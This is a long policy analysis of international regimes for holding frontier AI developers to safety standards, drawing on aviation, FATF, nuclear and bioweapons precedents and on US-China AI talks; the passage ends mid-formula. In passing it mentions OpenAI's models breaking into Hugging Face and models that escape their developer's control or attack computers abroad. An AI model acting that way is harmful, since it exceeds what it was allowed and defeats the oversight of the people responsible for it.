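DuPont could also replace CFCs with a more expensive product. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts it with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, but American strawberry growers, who liked no substitute as well, obtained exemptions for another decade. A developer that believes its most powerful models are its most valuable ones has more in common with the growers than with DuPont. A company that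 leads in safety techniques may be an exception, since a strict rule could create customers for those techniques.

If an international body audited governments, as ICAO does in aviation, it would not have to inspect every AI developer. The audits would first need detailed standards. ICAO's standards draw on decades of accident investigations, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure some of the main dangers. A downgrade would also have to deprive a country of something it wants. Thailand wanted more flights to rich countries, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have large markets of their own and would be the hardest to downgrade.

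Port inspection fits AI better in one way, because it doesn't depend on the home government's cooperation. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to foreign models on the European market, much as a port can inspect a foreign ship. But a developer, unlike a shipowner, can replace a model overnight after it has been inspected, or run a more dangerous one only inside its own laboratory. Market checks would miss that laboratory model, just as port inspections miss a ship that doesn't call at the port, like the *Eagle S* before Finland stopped it. Several proposals for an AI treaty start with the chips and data centres behind such models because these are physical.

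In all three industries, exclusion worked on those who needed access. South Korea needed American and European customers for its electronics, and most shipowners need the major ports. But Russia's airlines and the shadow fleet found other customers, and India and China could have stayed outside the ozone treaty and wanted to be paid to join. A developer like B, with a large home market and open-weight models, could probably withstand exclusion too, so other countries might have to offer its government something it wants.

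## How could an international system for holding AI developers to a standard work?

Aviation regulators decide whether to admit a foreign airline partly by judging the government that supervises it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI developers, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate their developers adequately, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI with the rest.

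### Certifying countries instead of companies

The system would work in five steps:

1. A new International AI Organisation (IAIO) sets minimum safety standards together with national regulators and developers.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and licenses its developers, their most powerful models and its large data centres.
3. The IAIO audits the country, and certifies it if its laws meet the standards and its regulator is able to enforce them.
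4. Certified countries ban imports of any product if AI from an uncertified country went into it.
5. Certified countries also stop exporting key inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.

Developers would deal mainly with the licences. A company would need a licence to train models above a certain size, and another for each model that used more than perhaps 10^24 computing operations. It would have to describe the model, the training data and the computers before it started training. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a licence, and could lose it for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. A developer that avoided its regulator would therefore struggle to find anywhere to train its models.

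Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO certify countries, mainly because this would help protect secrets. An inspector who checks whether a frontier model is safe may learn how the developer built it, and some states apparently used the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, to gain nuclear know-how. If each country inspects its own developers, fewer secrets cross borders. Governments also give up less control, and a national regulator can respond quickly to a breach.

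The drawback is weaker assurance. Company A can learn from a certificate that company B's regulator is competent, but not whether B has run its tests. A regulator may also be lenient with a company its country depends on, as happened with carmakers in Europe.

Members would be tempted to keep buying cheap models from uncertified countries and leave others to enforce the trade bans. Export limits are costly too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly tight American chip controls would cut US companies off from major foreign markets. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a country that stops enforcing the trade restrictions should lose its own certificate. They accept that this version would be harder to launch and could fall apart if one large market left.

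The system covers only civilian AI, so B's government could exempt a project by putting it under military control. Existing laws have the same gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable exemptions across the countries it covers.

### How money-laundering rules grade countries

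The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, already judges countries in a similar way. It rates each country's laws against 40 recommendations and its performance on 11 outcomes that indicate whether the laws work. According to FATF, a country comes under review if, for example, it falls short on 20 recommendations or scores "low" on six outcomes.

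The country then has a year to improve before FATF lists it publicly. If it makes too little progress, it has to commit to an action plan and goes on the "grey list", according to *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025). The grey list is mostly a warning. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not call for extra checks on business with the listed countries. The "black list" is harsher. In October 2026 FATF again called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

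Many countries do reform. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly identified 112 of them. Of these, 85 had made the necessary changes and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. But reform is slow, and Ivory Coast left the grey list on 30 October 2026, two years after joining it (The Rio Times, *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List*, 2026).

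It is harder to tell whether FATF has reduced money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that the crime itself is hard to measure. An AI certifier could likewise see many countries pass the right laws and still have little evidence about what their developers do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has criteria for rating countries on cross-border enforcement, such as whether they have taken part in joint investigations or ruled on foreign AI providers since 2024, but a country could meet these criteria without making any developer more careful.

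### A club of willing countries

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on milestones within six months of a global summit. More than three years later, there is no International AI Organization (IAIO). A smaller group of governments might find it easier to agree.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club built around the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to a common standard, share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer members, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar coalition of democracies that would use "digital border measures" against uncertified AI services.

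The club would offer rewards as well as threats. Members could receive cheap access to frontier models, computing power, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might collect the benefits and then leave. The club could reduce this risk by offering access to models that run in another member's data centres instead of handing over the models' weights, because it could later cut off access but couldn't take back the weights.

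Members of a club would probably trust one another with more sensitive information, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its rules. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a Chinese initiative, some groups admit countries that already share democratic values, while China seeks the widest membership it can and accepts less demanding rules in return. If each side built its own organisation, A and B could end up in different ones, and A would have little more assurance about B than it has now.

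### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop frontier AI development until researchers know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

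MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's law. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Under this treaty, A and B would both have to stop training frontier models, however careful they were. The draft also restricts research that would let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

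Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach the 10^24 cap, so smaller groups of chips are unlikely to exceed it. A cap is also easier to check than a safety standard, because inspectors can count chips.

The three designs differ sharply in how they deal with a suspected breach:

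| | Certification | Club | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a developer broke the rules? | Its home regulator | Its home regulator | Its home government, or the Executive Council (the United States and China) |
| Who decides that a country failed to enforce them? | The IAIO | The members, after inspections and peer reviews | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| How fast? | No set deadlines | No set deadlines | The accused country explains itself within 5 days, and opens a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request |
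| What happens next? | Loss of the certificate, then import bans and export limits | Expulsion, then loss of chips and AI models | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, and finally sabotage or military force |

The treaty is the fastest in theory, but either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would have both countries run their own intelligence operations, and would let any member with credible evidence of a serious breach take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. These include cyberattacks and air strikes, which the draft treats as a last resort. The council would review them afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Such threats would strongly deter cheating if governments believed them, but governments may not, because carrying them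 out would be so dangerous, especially against a nuclear power.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a milder treaty between NATO countries and China, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. He would let a country leave with four months' notice, because members would need to be able to respond to a rival outside the treaty, and the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country must also give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

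### What would happen to company B?

Suppose the IAIO has certified the countries of companies A and B. B declares that its new model can't help anyone plan a serious cyberattack, then releases it. On 1 March, the regulator in A's country tests the model and finds that it can. The dates in this example are invented, but the time B's country gets to correct itself follows FATF's practice.

A's regulator sends its result to B's regulator and the IAIO. At this stage the result is only a flag, because A's regulator may have made a mistake or may want to hurt a foreign competitor. B's regulator opens an inquiry, repeats the test and compares B's records with the data centre's logs. By 31 March it has established that B skipped some of the required tests.

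B now gets 60 days to run the tests and either fix the model or withdraw it. If it does so, the case ends around 30 May, perhaps with a fine.

If B misses the deadline, its regulator suspends its licence. Licensed data centres must stop working for B, and the other members close their markets to its models. This last step would need an extra agreement, because the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose applies to whole countries. The EU's list of banned airlines, which can name a single company, is a precedent.

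This all depends on B's regulator. Suppose that on 31 March it drops the inquiry because its government regards B as a national champion. The IAIO must then decide whether B's country still deserves its certificate. If an audit takes three months and the country gets a year to correct the problem, the IAIO can't withdraw the certificate until the end of June the following year, 16 months after the flag. Finke puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at about seven months, so B would have plenty of time to release a successor.

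Like a country-wide airline ban, decertification would also hurt careful companies in B's country, so the IAIO might hesitate to use it.

To act faster, members could allow any one of them to suspend B's model provisionally on the day it is flagged. A would benefit immediately, but a government could abuse this power to protect its own developers. Limiting the suspension to, say, 30 days and requiring the government to publish the evidence would make abuse harder.

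### When does it pay to join?

A government might join because it fears the technology, but its developers will favour joining only if compliance costs them less than exclusion from members' markets. Suppose compliance would cost a developer 12% of its revenue, counting tests, security and delayed releases. Let m be the share of its revenue that comes from member countries, and x the fraction of those sales that exclusion would stop. Exclusion would then cost the developer m × x of its revenue, so compliance costs less if m × x is more than 12%.

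| Share of B's member-country sales that exclusion stops | Complying pays if member countries supply more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% of revenue |
| 75% | 16% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 10% | Never pays |

Suppose B has revenue of $10 billion, $2 billion of it from member countries, and compliance costs $1.2 billion. Complete exclusion from those countries would cost B $2 billion, so it complies. If half the excluded customers kept buying through resellers or by disguising their location, exclusion would cost only $1 billion, and B would do better not to comply.

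This incentive may not work on a developer with a large home market. If B earns 90% of its revenue at home and its country stays out, the members can take away at most 10%, so even complete exclusion isn't enough. They would have to make joining cheaper or staying out more expensive. If shared testing facilities cut the cost of compliance to 5% of revenue, exclusion would work as long as it stopped more than half of B's foreign sales. Without any cut in compliance costs, if losing imported chips would cost B another 8% of revenue, complete exclusion would work when sales in member countries made up more than 4% of B's revenue, rather than 12%.

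The thresholds in the table are probably too low because a company that loses a sale also saves the cost of serving that customer. If B loses 60 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, it needs to earn more than 20% of its revenue in member countries, or 40% if exclusion is half effective.

B could also get its country to join and then skip the tests. If members have a 50% chance of catching and excluding it, that halves its expected loss from cheating. With the figures in the table, B would then gain from complying honestly only above 24% if exclusion is complete, and only above 48% if exclusion is half effective. So the members could attract developers by offering access to their markets and still fail to make them careful.

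### Would trade law allow the import ban?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between members' goods and services, but make exceptions for national security and for measures necessary to protect life or health. To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think bans based on an agreed international standard would probably pass this test, provided they work.

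A ban might not meet that condition. A ban that customers can easily evade contributes little to safety. A complaining country could also argue that testing each foreign model would restrict trade less than shutting out its whole industry. The importing country could reply that testing a finished model shows little about how the developer trained it or protects it from theft.

A dispute over shrimp is a close precedent. In the 1990s the United States banned imports of wild shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. Four Asian countries complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but not the way the United States applied it. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It had also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries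 even when the boats that caught it used turtle-safe equipment. The United States corrected these faults, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

AI certifiers could follow this example by accepting different laws that work equally well and admitting careful developers from uncertified countries. But someone would then have to inspect those developers individually, which jurisdictional certification is meant to avoid. In any case, the legal risk to a powerful country may be smaller than it looks, because the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

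### Poorer countries and smaller developers

A country may fail an audit because it lacks money and staff, even if it has no dangerous developers. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) acknowledged that low-income countries were over-represented on FATF's grey list, and more than half of the listed countries were in Sub-Saharan Africa. It added that this was changing, as FATF had recently listed Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco.

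In October 2024 FATF changed its rules to focus on richer countries and larger financial centres. The least developed countries now face active review only if they pose a significant risk, and can have two years to improve before the review starts. FATF (2024) expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. An AI certifier could go further and give a simplified certificate to any country without a large data centre, provided the full rules applied as soon as somebody built one.

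Trager and colleagues would also let the IAIO monitor companies for governments that asked for help, but leave punishment to those governments. This monitoring could give A better evidence about B than a certificate alone. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's and suggested that people might not trust a lift if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

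The effect of licensing on small developers depends largely on the compute threshold. Training a model with 10^24 operations takes roughly 700,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups could afford. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so a threshold at that level would spare nearly all of them. Licensing can protect incumbents, and two of the certification proposal's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, though they were not writing on its behalf. A higher threshold would address much of this concern, but it would also leave more models unchecked.

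### Open weights and outdated thresholds

An import ban puts little pressure on B if B gives its model away, because B then has no sales in member countries to lose. Members could ban products built on the model, but a company that had modified the model might be able to hide its origin. The training cap could at least prevent B from training a more capable model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model to find flaws in their own software, for instance, but attackers can also remove its safeguards. A certifier could decide model by model, allowing open release unless tests show that a model would seriously help attackers.

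Any threshold based on computing power also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to train an equally capable model. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over two years, and a licensing rule could then fail to cover it if the threshold stayed the same. Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered but bring in more small developers.

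MIRI's draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The changes last 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree for them to continue. Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO revise its standards regularly. But setting a good threshold may require knowledge of the latest training methods, which leading developers and their governments want to keep secret. The IAIO could accept a government's recommendation without the technical explanation, though rival governments would be suspicious of it.

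Rules can also stay in force after the danger has passed. Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the treaty altogether. For a limit on AI training, he recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely continue.

### How much power would the organisation have?

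The IAIO could not raid a company, fine it or close a market by itself, but if its decisions automatically triggered import bans, a mistaken or biased decertification could badly damage a country's AI industry. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and balancing them with other countries, technical experts and civil society. The leading countries might refuse to join if they had no special influence, but if they had too much, they could excuse their own developers and decertify rival countries. A right of appeal to an independent panel would offer some protection against such abuse.

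MIRI's draft would concentrate far more power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of its measures, such as tracking researchers and gathering chips in central facilities, but argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be much worse. This is a good answer only for someone who expects superintelligence to arrive and to obey its owners. Anyone who doubts either would have to accept surveillance to guard against a danger they think unlikely.

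The draft also gives most countries little say. They can recommend changes and attend a conference every three years, but only the Executive Council can amend the treaty. A country such as France or India would give up training frontier models without a vote on when it could start again.

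## What can be done when a powerful government stands behind the developer?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The nuclear inspection system has a similar weakness, and its inspectors have more than thirty years of experience with governments determined to break the rules.

### How nuclear inspectors report a government

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations with inspections, cameras, seals and laboratory samples. The agency puts the amount needed for one bomb at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, and aims to notice within about a month if a country diverts that much weapons-usable material.

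If a country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board of 35 governments can vote that the country is in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. These are the same five nuclear powers, and they let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, so it had probably separated more. North Korea refused to open two suspect sites, and in April 1993 the board reported the country to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the council only asked North Korea to reconsider.

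A deal with the United States then froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. The council imposed heavy sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed North Korea in September 2026, the White House did not say whether they still wanted it to disarm, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

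The Security Council was tougher on Iran. An exile group exposed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, the IAEA board found Iran in breach in 2005, and UN sanctions began in December 2006. The sanctions helped bring about a deal in 2015, under which Iran accepted tight limits on enriching uranium. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

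On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. That was enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By September 2026 a US war with Iran had sharply reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump and Xi were still calling on Iran to honour its promise not to build nuclear weapons (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026)).

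The designers of an AI treaty might copy one clause from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

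In both countries the inspectors did their job, and what happened next depended on what other governments were willing to do. Acting against the United States or China would be harder still, because both have nuclear weapons as well as UN Security Council vetoes. An inspectorate could tell company A that company B was cheating, but A would still need somebody with power over B's government.

### A treaty without inspectors

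The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments had no right to inspect the site. They got much better evidence in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had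 caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Diplomats spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI developers could make the same objections to inspections.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and lost little when the Soviet Union cheated, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that held back its best AI while a rival secretly kept developing its own might lose much more. Some of the Soviet programme's managers assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so the lack of inspections probably made it easier for them to justify their own violations.

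### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have agreed on very little. Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments decided to hold talks. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said afterwards that the two countries should "work together to promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first round of these talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

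The leaders met in Washington on 24 September. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by The Korea Times, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement also covered the channel and the November dialogue. It added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, Fortune reports.

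In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could eventually make A's and B's test results comparable.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged both countries to "guard against security risks" of AI and keep it under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told the leaders gathered there that he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

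Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should start a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control but no military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

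### What the agreement leaves out

The September agreement places no duty on any developer. It does not limit training, require safety tests or set penalties, and it gives neither country the right to inspect the other's laboratories. After the Shenzhen meeting, neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported a shared test or a working incident channel.

The governments have also not defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government might or might not have had to call China.

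Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents. It lists the kinds of facility it covers and requires a country to give prompt warning, including the time, place and nature of the accident, if a radioactive release could harm its neighbours. The United States and China could write a similar agreement for AI, perhaps covering any model that escapes its developer's control or attacks computers abroad.

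Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, accidents are easier to discuss than violations, because a government can report an accident without admitting that anybody broke a rule. The channel might stop China from mistaking an escaped American model for a deliberate attack, but it gives A no assurance about B's safety tests.

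### Withholding the chips

The United States can also act without China's consent to restrict what Chinese developers train. Since October 2022 it has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, including many chips made in other countries with American technology. This extraterritorial rule has unusual force because most leading AI chips are designed by American companies and made in a few foreign factories that depend on American tools.

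The US government has repeatedly revised its limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market to stay within the limits, and the government then restricted several of those too. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies (AsiaOne).

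US export controls on chips do seem to hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the first version of the rules. Chinese developers are still only some months behind American ones. The controls may be the reason they haven't caught up, or the gap may be small because the controls let too many chips through. It's hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited chips.

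Smuggling is one way around export controls on chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could do enough computation in about three weeks to reach California's threshold for a frontier developer. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The wide range of the estimate suggests that a treaty that relies on counting chips would be hard to verify, because inspectors would first have to find the ones already in China.

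A more basic problem with using the controls to enforce safety rules is that they apply to even the most careful Chinese developers, so B can't regain access by running its tests. To give B a reason to comply, Washington would have to offer it better chips in exchange for verified safety measures. American officials would dislike this, because the chips would also make B more competitive.

The offer may also be losing its value. Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the United States has a few years to trade chips for safety. China can also apply pressure, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports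 in response to American tariffs. The two governments had still not settled their disputes over chips when the Shenzhen meeting ended (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

Chip controls also can't stop a developer from learning from a rival's finished model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than independently working out how to produce such good answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

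On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

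The Chinese reply is partly right. Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and no law specifically forbids it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and creating fake accounts is hard to call standard practice. The American companies can close the accounts, but collecting damages from a company in Hangzhou would be harder.

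A distilled model may acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so the original developer's spending on safety may not make the copy safer. But distillation weakens a common argument against American restraint. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, Chinese developers would also slow down when American ones did, because they would have less to copy. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said distillation was only one of several factors, in which case they would slow down less.

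### Is the lead worth racing for?

Bessent has called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On this view, a safety rule that delays American developers by a few months could be more dangerous than the accidents it prevents.

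Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to speed up its own development so much that a small lead could become a decisive one. An agreement between near-equals would then be unstable, because either side could break the agreement and win. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a clear lead first, use part of that lead to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it was obvious that they would win.

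Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

- **The lead will last.** The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow developers down a lot.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and cites research on environmental rules, which found mostly small effects on competitiveness.
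- **Racing makes the country safer.** Abiri expects it to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, including to the country's enemies, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

The evidence for the first point can support either side. If leads last only months, a country gains little by sacrificing safety for one, but it could also lose its lead by spending a few months on testing. Which matters more depends on whether a short lead can become permanent, as Aschenbrenner expects. A 2% gap on benchmarks can't settle that. Environmental rules are also weak evidence about rules that make a developer delay its best product, and Abiri's case is weakest for such rules.

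Rendall and colleagues accept that falling behind is dangerous, but they also consider the dangers of war and of losing human control over AI. They point out that AI is harder for governments to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge who is stronger. If a country thought its rival would soon be able to find all its nuclear submarines, or gain some other decisive advantage, it might strike first in a crisis. The fear alone could cause this, even if such an advantage is impossible, as some experts think.

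They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and together with China, and avoid provoking a race. They don't think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American sprint could push China into racing, but if they have misjudged China, the United States would lose some of its lead by following their advice. When the United States acts alone, A would still bear burdens that B avoids, but many security measures, such as protecting models from theft, also help a country keep its lead.

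### Would China keep an agreement?

The closest test is a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their own companies. The agreement had no inspectors, but the United States had threatened sanctions beforehand. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese attacks on companies had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun about a year before the promise. In late 2018 a senior American official said publicly that China had broken the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose.

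The Soviet Union corrected one violation that it could not hide. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. But the United States made progress on a new arms treaty conditional on the radar's removal. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and the Soviet Union then dismantled the radar because it wanted the new treaty more. Nothing comparable had restrained its biological weapons programme, which satellites could not identify.

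China has reasons to distrust the United States too. Washington left the Iran deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran had complied, and it has changed its chip rules several times in four years. Some American officials also want to keep their country ahead permanently, which gives China little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the current order.

Chinese experts who comment in public are nonetheless fairly hopeful. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) called the reopening of talks a "procedural breakthrough" and discussed whether it could lead to practical cooperation and risk management. A later commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's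 working-level mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Scholars in China have limited freedom to contradict their government, so these comments are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to discuss than of what it would accept.

### When would an agreement hold?

Neither government has to trust the other if cheating doesn't pay. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 4 points to a government. Successful cheating would bring it W points, and detection would cost it L. If q is the chance of detection, the government does at least as well by complying when

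4 ≥ (1 − q) × W − q × L,

which means q must be at least (W − 4)/(W + L). The values below are invented.

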